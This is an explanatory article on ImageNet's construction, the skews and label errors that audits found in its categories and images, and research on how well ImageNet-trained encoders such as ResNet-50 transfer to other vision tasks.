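# Biases of ImageNet-trained image encoders in transfer learning, and attempts to filter and rebalance ImageNet's categories

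## How ImageNet-trained networks became the standard starting point

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that a team at Princeton University first published in 2009. Researchers use it to train neural networks to name the main object in a picture. For more than a decade, engineers have also adapted these trained networks to other tasks, such as reading medical scans or sorting photographs of the sky by cloud type. This is called transfer learning. Its main advantage is that a network already trained on ImageNet usually needs far fewer labelled examples of the new task than one that starts from random numbers.

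The first round of training is called pre-training. ImageNet is the source dataset, and the images of the new task form the target dataset. Engineers carry over to the new task the part of the network called the encoder, or backbone, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features. A small output layer turns the features into an answer.

Because so many systems start from the same few encoders, any imbalance in ImageNet may affect unrelated tasks. The most widely used version of the dataset has over a hundred categories of dog and three of people. Researchers have asked what biases an encoder picks up from this dataset, whether those biases persist after adaptation to a new task, and whether a different choice of categories would help. The answers depend largely on how ImageNet's makers chose and filled the categories, and on how much of the network changes during adaptation.

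### Building ImageNet

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) took the concepts for ImageNet from WordNet, a database of English that groups words with the same meaning into synsets. Each synset stands for one concept, and "is a" links join the synsets into a tree. A husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and so on up to mammal. WordNet holds about 80,000 noun synsets, and the team aimed to collect 500 to 1,000 clean photographs for most of them.

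To find candidates, the ImageNet team sent the synonyms in each synset to several image search engines. Search engines return at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the team used more queries. For "whippet", which WordNet defines as a small slender dog of greyhound type, they added "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave over 10,000 candidates per synset on average, but only around a tenth of search results showed the right thing.

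Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read the definition of a synset and marked the candidate images that contained the object. Several workers voted on each image, with more votes required for harder concepts. For each synset, the team first had at least ten people judge a sample of images, then used their agreement to estimate how reliable a given set of votes was. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that an image showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat.

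In a check of 80 categories drawn at random from different levels of ImageNet's hierarchy, an average of 99.7% of the images were correct. But for *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022), ecologists reviewed 13,450 wild-animal photographs and judged about 12% of the labels wrong.

The 2009 release of ImageNet held 3.2 million images in 5,247 synsets, and animals already dominated it. Nearly half the images were of mammals (862,000) or birds (705,000), compared with 157,000 of furniture. Deng and colleagues considered this density a strength and pointed out that no other vision dataset offered 147 categories of dog.

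### The 1,000 categories of the challenge

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the full ImageNet had grown to 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets by August 2014. Most research uses ImageNet-1k, a much smaller classification set that the organisers of a yearly contest drew from the full collection. In its final form, ImageNet-1k has 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

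The full ImageNet dataset is easy to confuse with ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-category set from 2012. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that "a model trained on ImageNet" typically means a model trained on the 1,000-category set. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), lecture notes written largely by the AI model Claude Sonnet 5, mistakenly calls ImageNet-1k "the full ImageNet dataset".

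The organisers of the ImageNet contest took three years to settle its list of 1,000 categories. Throughout, no category could be an ancestor of another in the tree, so the list could not contain both "dog" and "husky". In 2010 the organisers drew synsets at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 categories because the contest now also required programs to locate the object, and a category such as "New Zealand beach" has no distinct object to draw a box around. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test whether programs could distinguish very similar things. The list has not changed since.

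*Patterns, predictions, and actions* remarks that the motive for the exact choice of categories is not entirely clear. Russakovsky and colleagues do give a reason for the dog categories, which relates to the contest. Nothing in their account suggests that anyone chose the categories so that the networks could be reused for other tasks, a practice that barely existed in 2012.

### From contest entry to reusable features

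AlexNet, a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Convolutional networks slide small learned filters across an image and stack the results in layers. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million adjustable weights. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, and its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the test images. The runner-up's error rate was more than ten percentage points higher. Two of the seven networks were trained first on the full ImageNet and then on the contest's 1,000 categories, so the entry already used a form of transfer learning.

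Researchers at the contest's workshop argued over what the win meant. It was unclear whether success on ImageNet would carry over to other tests, including PASCAL VOC, the established benchmark for object detection, in which a program must find every object in a cluttered scene.

Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, trained their own copy of AlexNet on ImageNet-1k, froze its weights, and used the outputs of its late layers as features describing each new image. They then trained only a linear classifier on these features, which adds them up with one set of weights per category. On Caltech-101, a collection of 101 kinds of object, this reached 86.9% accuracy with 30 training images per category, compared with 84.3% for the best earlier method, which combined five hand-designed features. The earlier method used no outside images, as Donahue and colleagues acknowledged, so the comparison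 doesn't separate the effect of the network from that of the ImageNet data. They also released their code and the trained weights, so other groups could extract the same features, even without a graphics processor.

Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, tested tasks further from the original one. They took 4,096 features from OverFeat, another network trained on the contest data, and gave them to a linear classifier for indoor scenes, bird species, flowers and attributes of people. With the plain features, the classifier trailed the best methods without a convolutional network on birds, flowers and indoor scenes, where it scored 58.4% against 64.0%. After the researchers added cropped and rotated copies of the training pictures and rescaled the features, the classifier beat the hand-designed methods on all three, scoring 69.0% on indoor scenes. They recommended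 that any new recognition algorithm should have to beat generic features with a simple classifier.

Both groups had left the encoder unchanged, but Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) trained it further in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*. Their system, R-CNN, proposes about 2,000 regions of an image that might contain an object, computes features for each region, and classifies them. After pre-training the network on ImageNet-1k, the researchers replaced its 1,000-way output layer with a randomly initialized one sized for the 20 PASCAL categories plus background. They then trained the whole network on image regions. They set the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, to a tenth of its initial value in pre-training so that the new data would not erase what the network had learned.

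This second round of training raised mean average precision, the standard detection score, by 8 points. The finished system settled the workshop argument for detection by scoring 53.7% on the 2010 edition of PASCAL VOC, compared with 35.1% for a system that used the same region proposals but hand-designed features.

In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) called pre-training on ImageNet followed by adaptation the "de facto standard" in computer vision. They listed its uses in action recognition, human pose estimation, image segmentation, optical flow (tracking motion between video frames) and captioning.

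### Inside a ResNet

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), from Microsoft Research, introduced the encoder that most people came to use. It addressed the problem that deeper networks were doing worse than shallow ones, even though the extra layers could simply copy their input and so should have done no harm. A plain 34-layer network got 28.54% of ImageNet-1k validation images wrong on its first guess, compared with 27.94% for an 18-layer one. The deeper network also made more errors on its own training images, which rules out overfitting. The training procedure was failing to find a solution as good as the shallower network's, although one existed.

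Their remedy was to give each small group of layers a shortcut. If x is the input to the group and F(x) is what its layers compute, the output is

y = F(x) + x

so the layers need to learn only the difference between the input and the desired output, the "residual" that gives the ResNet its name. Where the best thing to do is nothing, training can push F towards zero, which is easier than making several layers reproduce their input exactly. With shortcuts the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, while the 18-layer network stayed about where it was, at 27.88%. The shortcuts in this comparison added no weights, so the gain cannot come from a bigger model. A combination of such networks, up to 152 layers deep, won the 2015 contest.

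The 50-layer version, ResNet-50, is very common in work on transfer learning. Suppose its input is a photograph of a cloudy sky, scaled to 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. The network treats the photograph as a grid, which it repeatedly makes coarser while using more numbers to describe each cell.

| Stage | What happens | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Input | colour photograph | 224 × 224 × 3 |
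| First convolution | 64 filters, each 7 × 7 pixels | 112 × 112 × 64 |
| Second stage | pooling, then 3 residual blocks | 56 × 56 × 256 |
| Third stage | 4 residual blocks | 28 × 28 × 512 |
| Fourth stage | 6 residual blocks | 14 × 14 × 1,024 |
| Fifth stage | 3 residual blocks | 7 × 7 × 2,048 |
| Average pooling | mean over the 49 cells | 2,048 |
| Output layer | one score per category | 1,000 |

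Each residual block has three layers of filters. Sixteen blocks make 48 layers, and the first convolution and the output layer bring the total to 50. When a block's output differs in size from its input x, a small extra layer on the shortcut resizes x so that the two can be added.

After the fifth stage the sky photograph has become a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell. Average pooling takes the mean of each number over the 49 cells, which discards where in the picture something was and keeps how strongly it was present. The 2,048 averages are the features. Call them z. The output layer has a weight vector w and a constant b for each category k, and computes a score and then a probability:

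s_k = w_k · z + b_k  
p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The final layer of a network trained on ImageNet-1k outputs 1,000 scores, one for each category. To sort images of skies into seven types, an engineer replaces that layer with one that outputs seven scores. The new layer has 14,343 weights to learn, while the old one had just over two million. The swap removes the list of ImageNet's category names but keeps the features, which pre-training shaped to tell those 1,000 categories apart.

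### Three ways to use the same architecture

The new output layer always has to learn from the target dataset. Practice differs in what happens to the rest.

Fixed-feature transfer freezes the encoder and trains only the output layer, as in the experiments of Donahue and Razavian. This takes little compute because each image's features need to be computed only once. But the encoder cannot adapt to the new task, so if it gives two images the same features, no output layer can separate them.

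Fine-tuning, which R-CNN used, continues to update all the encoder's weights, normally in small steps. The network can learn cues it lacked and lose ones that do not help. But small steps may leave the weights near where they started, so experiments are needed to find out whether a bias in the encoder survives.

An engineer can also train the architecture from random starting weights, using only the target dataset. The resulting network contains nothing learned from ImageNet's photographs, though ImageNet still influenced its design, since He and colleagues tested their choices on it.

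Birchfield's notes include a small demonstration with 15 training pictures each of cats and trucks. A small network trained from scratch classified 63.6% of test images correctly. When its encoder was pre-trained on 600 pictures of airplanes and cars, the same network reached 69.5% with the encoder frozen and 76.7% with fine-tuning. A frozen ResNet-18 with ImageNet weights reached 98.1%. Birchfield acknowledges that this last figure overstates the benefit of transfer learning, because ImageNet already contains cats and several kinds of vehicle. Comparisons on serious target tasks have produced more mixed results.

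Software libraries made it easy to start from an ImageNet-trained network. Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, can load a ResNet with its ImageNet-1k weights in one line of code. The Keras library can do the same and has an option to leave off the 1,000-way output layer.

These weights were still in ordinary use in 2026. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski, 2026) sorted sky photographs into seven types by passing the 2,048 pooled features of a frozen Keras ResNet-50 through a 256-unit layer to a seven-way output. The system classified 63.5% of the test set correctly with 100 labelled training images and 73.5% with all 10,000. Bou Dagher and colleagues review newer designs for cloud classification, including hybrids of convolutional networks and transformers, but they kept ResNet-50 as "a strong and widely used visual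 feature extractor" because they were studying how many labels the task needs. They tested no other encoder, so the study is evidence of the practice but does not show that ResNet-50 was the best choice. Birchfield's notes also call ImageNet-pretrained backbones the default starting point in practice. Neither source treats the practice as needing much defence, but two sources cannot establish how common it is.

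### What the 1,000 categories contain

An encoder with standard ImageNet weights has learned from a list of categories fixed in 2012. Several groups have counted what is on that list.

| Kind of thing | Categories out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All animals | 398 |
| Dogs | 118 |
| Wild mammals | 93 |
| Wild birds | 57 |
| Insects | 27 |
| House cats | 5 |
| Bears | 4 |
| People | 3 |

The animal total and the figures for wild mammals, birds and insects come from Luccioni and Rolnick, who divide the total into 269 categories of wild animals, 127 breeds of domestic animals and 2 extinct creatures, the trilobite and the triceratops. The counts of dogs, cats and bears follow from the category numbers in *L-WISE* (2024), a study of how people learn to classify images. Russakovsky and colleagues give 120 dog breeds, a difference of two that probably comes from borderline cases such as wild dogs.

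Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Fairer Datasets* that the three categories of people are scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. People appear in many other photographs, holding a fish or sitting next to a dog, but those photographs are labeled as the fish or the dog. Full ImageNet, by contrast, had 2,832 categories of people, about 13% of its total, and many of them were offensive.

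ImageNet-1k has 118 categories for dogs and 3 for people. This is category skew, the uneven division of a dataset's categories among different kinds of thing. ImageNet-1k still looks balanced by the usual measure, the number of images per category, because each category has between 732 and 1,300 training images. But at the average of 1,281 per category, about 151,000 training photographs have a dog label and fewer than 4,000 have a person label. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) asks whether such a list captures human experience as a whole or mainly the outlook of dog owners.

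Category skew affects which features an encoder learns. Pre-training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty over all the images, where the penalty for each image is −log p and p is the probability the network gave to the right category. About 12% of the terms in that average come from photographs of dogs, and the right answer for each is a breed. A network that recognises every dog only as a dog still incurs most of the penalty on those photographs, so training strongly favours features for coats, ears and muzzles. It only weakly favours features that distinguish people, since very few of the categories depend on telling one person from another.

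Having about a hundred similar dog breeds among ImageNet's categories does not necessarily harm transfer. Huh and colleagues reported in 2016 that some researchers thought the breeds helped, because they made the network's task harder and so produced better features for everything. They added that almost everyone in the field had an opinion on what made ImageNet work, but that there was very little evidence.

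The images within a single category can also be unevenly distributed, which is called within-category skew. ImageNet-1k has one category for "jay", a name that covers many species around the world, but Luccioni and Rolnick found that 62% of its pictures show the blue jay, a bird of the United States. Pictures of people can be skewed by gender, skin colour or age, and pictures of objects by the country where they were taken. Fixing skew within categories doesn't fix skew in the choice of categories, or vice versa, so deleting a hundred dog breeds would not change the share of jay pictures that show blue jays.

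Within-category skew is harder to measure than category skew, which anyone can work out from the list of category names. Measuring within-category skew requires someone to look at the pictures, and Yang and colleagues had to ask crowd workers to judge the gender, skin colour and age of strangers from their photographs.

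## What audits of ImageNet's images and labels found

Several groups have audited ImageNet's images and labels, but they examined different parts of the dataset. The main geographic study used full ImageNet, and the main count of faces used the training images of ImageNet-1k. The most careful label checks covered only the 50,000 validation images, which are used to measure a network's accuracy, not to train it.

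### Where the photographs come from

ImageNet has no record of where its pictures were taken. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) used web addresses and accompanying text to assign a country to as many of the 14 million images as they could. About 45% of the images they could place came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China.

Shankar and colleagues do not state how many ImageNet images they could locate. They say they had less success than with Open Images, a similar dataset, where they located about 2 million of 9 million. The images they could not locate may come from a different mix of countries, so the 45% is a rough figure. The general pattern is better supported, because DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) also found it, using a different method, in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* They mapped the locations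 of ImageNet pictures that came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and few were from Africa, India, China or South-East Asia.

DeVries and colleagues attribute part of this to language, since most image datasets start from a list of English words. When they searched Flickr for the same nouns in English and Hindi, the results looked clearly different. *Auditing ImageNet* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2019) points out that ImageNet's makers translated their queries, but Chinese was the only language they used from outside Western Europe.

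Shankar and colleagues also asked workers in Hyderabad, India, to find online pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities, and tested an Inception V3 network with ImageNet weights on them. The network often labelled the bridegrooms "chain mail", a kind of armour. In every case the researchers examined, the network depended most on the face rather than the clothes. This is direct evidence of a failure in an ImageNet-trained network, though on very few categories. The workers also relied on web search, which itself uses image classifiers, so the test may have missed the hardest pictures.

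### Household objects in rich and poor homes

DeVries and colleagues tested five commercial recognition services and a ResNet-101 on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from 264 homes in 54 countries that records each family's monthly income. The test covered 117 kinds of object, and people judged whether any of a system's five best guesses was right. All six systems identified the soap in one Nepalese home as food. Overall, accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes living on less than $50 a month than for homes with more than $3,500, and about 15 points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States.

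It is unclear how much of this gap comes from ImageNet. The ResNet-101 was trained on a different dataset, Tencent ML Images, and DeVries and colleagues do not report what the commercial services were trained on.

The same problem affects a newer test, *GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which contains 61,940 pictures of 40 kinds of object, taken by paid contributors in six world regions. The paper tested CLIP, a model that learns from web pictures and their captions, and a model labelled "ImageNet". The "ImageNet" model classified 69.9% of the European pictures correctly and 62.7% of the African ones, while CLIP scored 85.8% and 78.7%. But only the output layer of the "ImageNet" model was trained on ImageNet. Its encoder was trained on PASS, a set of unlabelled Flickr pictures that also come mostly from North America and Western Europe. The skew seems to be common to web photographs,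 so replacing ImageNet with another web collection would not necessarily remove it.

In GeoDE, the gap between European and African pictures is almost the same for both models in percentage points, but CLIP makes fewer mistakes overall, so its gap is proportionally larger. CLIP fails 50% more often on African pictures than on European ones, while the weaker model fails 24% more often. Accuracy varies much more between regions for individual objects. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves from the Americas and 67% of those from East Asia.

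Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, compared 98 models on Dollar Street and GeoDE. On Dollar Street, the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa averaged 14.5 points for ResNets and was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, the figures were 5.0 and 6.5. As models improved on ImageNet, their Dollar Street accuracy rose almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa, and the gap was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest.

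Some of that growth is arithmetic, since a model that recognises few objects anywhere cannot have a large gap. On GeoDE, accuracy improved at similar rates across regions. Income may explain the difference between the two tests, because Dollar Street deliberately includes very poor homes, whereas GeoDE's contributors needed a phone that could run the collecting company's app.

Newer encoders have reduced these gaps but not closed them. The encoder in *DINOv3* (2025), trained on unlabelled pictures, scored 23% lower on low-income homes than on the richest ones. Its gap between Europe and Africa was over 14%, down from over 17% for its predecessor. In *STAMP*, Mahbub and Biswas (2026) tested 27 ImageNet models on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures, and the better models again gained more on higher-income homes.

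More data helps only a little. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained models on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion captioned web images, keeping computation the same. The hundredfold increase cut the error rate from 50.0% to 47.4% on Dollar Street and from 6.0% to 4.8% on GeoDE. They also found that keeping only images that closely match their captions, a common clean-up step, can make the data less culturally diverse.

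Some errors on Dollar Street come from its labels. The collection names many objects by their use, so a "refrigerator" in a poor home may be a pot that keeps things cool, and a "bed" may be a straw mat. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) introduces labels based on function, such as "object used for sleeping". Replacing object names with these labels narrowed the income gap for SigLIP 2, a recent relative of CLIP, but did not close it.

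### Who appears in the pictures

Dulhanty and Wong used software to estimate the age and gender of the people in ImageNet-1k's 1.28 million training images, because paying people to label so many would have cost too much. One network found the faces, and another, DEX, estimated the age and gender of each. By these estimates, 41.62% of the faces were female and 1.71% belonged to people over 60. Men aged 15 to 29 were the largest group, at 27.11%.

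Individual categories were far more lopsided. The most male categories included barracouta (94% male), ballplayer (93%) and tench, a freshwater fish (92%). The most female included brassiere (89% female), golden retriever (88%) and bikini (86%).

This method is circular because the model used to measure bias may itself be biased. Dulhanty and Wong tested DEX on portraits of politicians chosen for balance in gender and skin type. It correctly identified the gender of every man, but of only 83.57% of the women and 69% of the women with darker skin. They warned that their gender figures for ImageNet would be biased as a result.

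The likely size of the distortion is easy to estimate. Let p be the true share of female faces, a the share of women that the model labels correctly, and b the same share for men. The measured share m is then

m = a·p + (1 − b)(1 − p)

which gives p = (m − 1 + b) / (a + b − 1). With the error rates from the politicians' portraits, a measured share of 41.62% would mean a true share of 49.8%, almost exactly half. DEX made a different mix of errors on APPA-REAL, another test set, with 88.04% of women and 94.15% of men correct. Those rates give 43.5%. Nobody knows which rates fit ImageNet's pictures better, so the overall imbalance could be moderate or nearly absent. The extreme categories hold up much better. Even with the first set of rates, the male share for tench falls only from 92% to 91%.

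Using another face model, *Large image datasets* (2020) reports a very different count of 73,746 male and 26,840 female faces in ImageNet, which would make only 27% of them female. It also notes that such models' results differ widely. Yang and colleagues chose not to use face detectors because these, too, can be biased.

### Wild animals

Labels are easier to check reliably on photographs of animals than on photographs of people, because a specialist can usually name the species. Luccioni and Rolnick had 20 ecologists check the wild animals, each with at least graduate-level training in a particular group of animals. One to three of them judged each validation image independently, and the majority decided. Ties counted in favour of the original label, so the overall error rate of 12.3% is, if anything, slightly low.

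Errors ranged from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles, and in 16 categories at least half the images were wrong. Many mistakes follow from the reliance on search engines and untrained workers:

- Nearly all the images of the black-footed ferret, an endangered species, show pet ferrets.
- "Kit fox" is a species, but "kit" also means a young fox, and 92% of the images are wrong, mostly because they show the young of other foxes.
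- The goldfinch category refers to a bird of Europe, Africa and Asia. 90% of its images are wrong, and most of those show the American goldfinch.

The goldfinch is part of a wider geographic pattern, since 71% of the misidentified birds were species found in the United States. The choice of categories also favors US species. ImageNet-1k has 25 categories that each name a single species of bird, and 60% of those species live in the United States, compared with 8.4% of all bird species.

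The specialists also found that 11.9% of the categories overlapped with another category. ImageNet-1k has both "African elephant" and "tusker", and both "mongoose" and "meerkat", although a meerkat is a mongoose. The contest's rule against such pairs relied on the WordNet tree, which evidently did not include these overlaps.

A correctly labeled image can still show its subject in a misleading setting. Across five fish categories, including tench, barracouta, sturgeon and gar, 61.6% of the images contain people, usually an angler holding up the catch. This probably explains why those four fish appear on Dulhanty and Wong's list of the most male categories.

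### Relabelling the validation images

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images and released the new labels as ReImageNet. They trained seven annotators, none of them a specialist in fine-grained subjects such as wildlife, and divided the 1,000 categories into 97 groups of related ones. Before labelling a group, an annotator studied its images and wrote a working definition of each category. The annotators then drew a box around every immediately noticeable object and gave it all the labels that fit. Software suggested labels, which they could accept or reject.

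Annotators found about 12% of the original labels wrong. Of the mislabeled images, 1,886 (3.8% of all images checked) contain no object from any of the 1,000 categories, 2,763 have one valid label that differs from the original, and 1,387 have several valid labels that do not include the original. One photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a similar-looking American snake. The annotators traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

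A third of all the images (33.3%) have more than one valid label, so even a correct label can be incomplete. A picture labelled "barbershop" also shows a television, a vase and a wall clock, all of which are ImageNet categories. In such cases, the original label often depended on the search query that had found the picture. A network that answered "television" would have been marked wrong even though the answer was correct.

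Four groups had already relabelled some or all of these images. In 2020, Beyer and colleagues released ReaL, Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues published their multi-label annotations, and Tsipras and colleagues published ImageNetMultiLabel. Northcutt and colleagues published Label Errors in 2021. Volkov and colleagues sorted the images in each set by whether the relabelling kept the original label, and the percentages below are calculated from their counts.

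| Relabelling | Images checked | Several valid labels | No valid label | Original label rejected, including images with no valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReaL | 50,000 | 14.9% | 6.3% | 15.4% |
| Multi-label annotations | 20,000 | 18.3% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| ImageNetMultiLabel | 10,000 | 21.6% | 3.2% | 18.0% |
| Label Errors | 5,440 | 11.0% | 16.4% | 42.1% |
| ReImageNet | 50,000 | 33.3% | 3.8% | 12.1% |

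Northcutt and colleagues checked only images that a program had flagged as suspicious, so the 42.1% for Label Errors does not apply to ImageNet as a whole. The predictions of EVA-02, a strong recent classifier, match the original label on 63% of those flagged images and on 91% of the full validation set.

Error estimates also depend on whether images without a valid label count as errors. Not counting them would lower ReaL's figure from 15.4% to 9.1%. The share of images found to have several labels depends on how thoroughly annotators search. Volkov and colleagues first asked for every visible object and later dropped the tiny ones, and they attribute their high figure to this thorough first step.

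The groups also disagreed about what the categories mean. When a category's definition did not fit most of its images, Volkov and colleagues preferred to change the definition. For example, WordNet defines "ear" as a spike of grain, but the images overwhelmingly show corn. Changing the definition makes some labels correct that would otherwise count as errors. Luccioni and Rolnick's specialists judged the animals against the existing names, so their 12.3% and ReImageNet's 12% agree partly by chance.

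ReImageNet has its own weaknesses. All seven annotators have a European background, and the software's suggestions may have influenced them. A second round of checks was still under way when Volkov and colleagues published, though they expected only minor changes.

### From the data to the encoder

Some evidence suggests that classifiers learn ImageNet's labelling mistakes. Volkov and colleagues examined images whose only valid label differs from the original. EVA-02 gave the corrected label for 36% of them, and GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, did so for 46%. On images where the original label was the only valid one, EVA-02 gave that label for 97% and GPT-5.4 for 81%. A classifier that had learned ImageNet's labelling patterns would show this pattern of results, although the two models differ in many other ways.

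These are the answers of a finished classifier, and engineers discard its output layer when they reuse the encoder. An audit cannot show whether a flaw has also shaped the features. Neither Luccioni and Rolnick nor Volkov and colleagues examined the images that encoders learn from, and Volkov and colleagues make no claim about the training set, which differs somewhat from the validation set. Even if a skew does reach the features, it may have no effect on a new task. In *ImageNet Misrepresents Biodiversity, But Does It Matter For Pretraining?*, Iyer, Rolnick and colleagues found that the benefit of pre-training for a bird species was not strongly related to how well ImageNet represented that species.

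## How well ImageNet features transfer across tasks

For years, researchers largely assumed that ImageNet features were useful for almost any task, and that networks with higher ImageNet scores would transfer better. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) was the first systematic test of this assumption.

### Sixteen networks on twelve datasets

Kornblith and colleagues compared 16 convolutional networks from the Inception, ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet and NASNet families. The networks' top predictions were correct for between 71.6% and 80.8% of the ImageNet-1k validation images. The researchers retrained all 16 on ImageNet-1k with the same settings instead of downloading trained versions, and this precaution turned out to determine the result.

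They then adapted each network to 12 datasets with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. Some datasets cover broad kinds of object, others require fine distinctions between bird species, car models or dishes of food, and two cover textures and scenes. For fixed-feature transfer, the researchers trained a logistic regression classifier (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities). They also fine-tuned every network and trained every architecture from random weights. In both cases they tried dozens of combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), so that poorly suited settings would not put any network at a disadvantage.

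The table gives the correlation r between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its average accuracy on the 12 datasets. An r of 1 means the points, one per network, lie exactly on a rising line. The square of r is the share of the variation between networks that a straight line accounts for.

| Method | r | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-feature transfer | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Training from scratch | 0.55 | 0.30 |
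| Fixed-feature transfer with publicly released weights | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The networks trained from scratch were not trained on any ImageNet images, so the correlation of 0.55 must come from their architectures. It was much stronger on the five datasets with more than 10,000 training images (0.86) than on the seven smaller ones (0.29, too weak to distinguish from chance). When training data is plentiful, ImageNet accuracy may therefore predict performance in good part because it reflects the quality of a network's architecture, regardless of the features the network learned from ImageNet.

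These coefficients describe averages. The 0.99 is based on each network's mean performance over 12 datasets, which smooths out cases where a network does unusually well or badly on one of them. An engineer with a single target dataset cannot expect the ImageNet ranking to hold so closely.

### Comparing accuracies as odds

To average results over easy and hard datasets, the researchers converted each accuracy p to its log odds, or logit:

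logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, an increase of Δ multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^Δ, whatever the starting accuracy. On Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 makes and models of car, an Inception v4 network classified 92.7% of the test photographs correctly after training from scratch and 93.3% after fine-tuning from ImageNet weights. Pre-training therefore raised the odds from 92.7/7.3 ≈ 12.7 to 93.3/6.7 ≈ 13.9, an increase of about 10%. Starting from 50% accuracy, the same 0.6-point gain would have raised the odds by only 2.4%.

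The conversion allows gains to be compared, but this one is still small. With ImageNet-1k pre-training, the network classified about 48 more of the 8,041 images correctly.

### Training settings that spoil frozen features

When Kornblith and colleagues tested publicly released weights, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer accuracy for fixed features fell to 0.37. A correlation at least that large would occur by chance alone about one time in six. ResNets and DenseNets transferred better than networks with clearly higher ImageNet accuracy. The released network that transferred best was a ResNet-152 that scored 76.8% on ImageNet, while NASNet-A Large scored 82.7%.

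The researchers traced the discrepancy to four settings that the makers of the Inception networks had used and several later teams had copied:

- Label smoothing sets the training target for the right category slightly below 100% and spreads the remainder evenly over all the categories.
- Dropout switches off a random share of the features at each training step.
- An auxiliary head is a second output layer, attached partway through the network during training.
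- Batch normalisation standardises a layer's outputs. The Inception version left out a parameter that lets the network rescale them afterwards.

These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point. On frozen features, though, switching from the usual Inception settings to the best ones made about as much difference as switching from the worst to the best of the 16 networks. ResNets and DenseNets were usually trained without the harmful settings, while several of the released networks with the highest ImageNet scores were trained with the most harmful combination, which hid the advantage of their architectures. When all the networks were retrained with the same settings, the best one's average odds of a correct answer were 26% higher than those of the best released network.

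Kornblith and colleagues measured this damage more than they explained it. For label smoothing, the arithmetic suggests a reason. With a smoothing strength ε and 1,000 categories, the target probabilities are

q_right = 1 − ε + ε/1000  
q_wrong = ε/1000 for each of the other 999

Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 sets the training targets at 90.01% for the right category and 0.01% for each wrong one. The penalty is lowest when the network matches these targets, which requires it to give every wrong category the same score. A husky looks much more like a malamute than like a teapot, but label smoothing penalises a network whose scores reflect that. A classifier for a new task could have used such resemblances to separate things that ImageNet does not name.

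Dropout and the auxiliary head may harm transfer in other ways. Dropout may encourage a network to store the same information in several features, which leaves fewer distinct ones, and an auxiliary head may push the middle layers to sort by ImageNet category early on. These explanations are conjectures, but the researchers did test a simpler one, that the affected networks had trained for too long. They evaluated an Inception v4 network every 12 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images). With the harmful settings, earlier versions transferred better than the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy, but on most datasets none matched the best version trained without those settings. Not every such technique is harmful, since removing weight decay made the features substantially worse on every dataset except one of aircraft.

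The four settings did much less damage when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights than when they kept the encoder frozen. Dropout and the auxiliary head sometimes even helped, but only when the researchers also used them during fine-tuning.

ImageNet accuracy is also a poor guide to how well networks transfer after adversarial training, which uses pictures with tiny pixel changes chosen to cause mistakes. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that these networks score lower on ImageNet but often transfer better than ordinary ones.

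### Pre-training against training from scratch

In experiments by Kornblith and colleagues, fine-tuning from ImageNet weights beat training from scratch for 189 of the 192 combinations of network and dataset. The gain was very small on the Stanford Cars and FGVC Aircraft datasets. On FGVC Aircraft, which covers 100 types of aircraft, Inception v4 scored 88.8% from scratch and 89.0% with fine-tuning.

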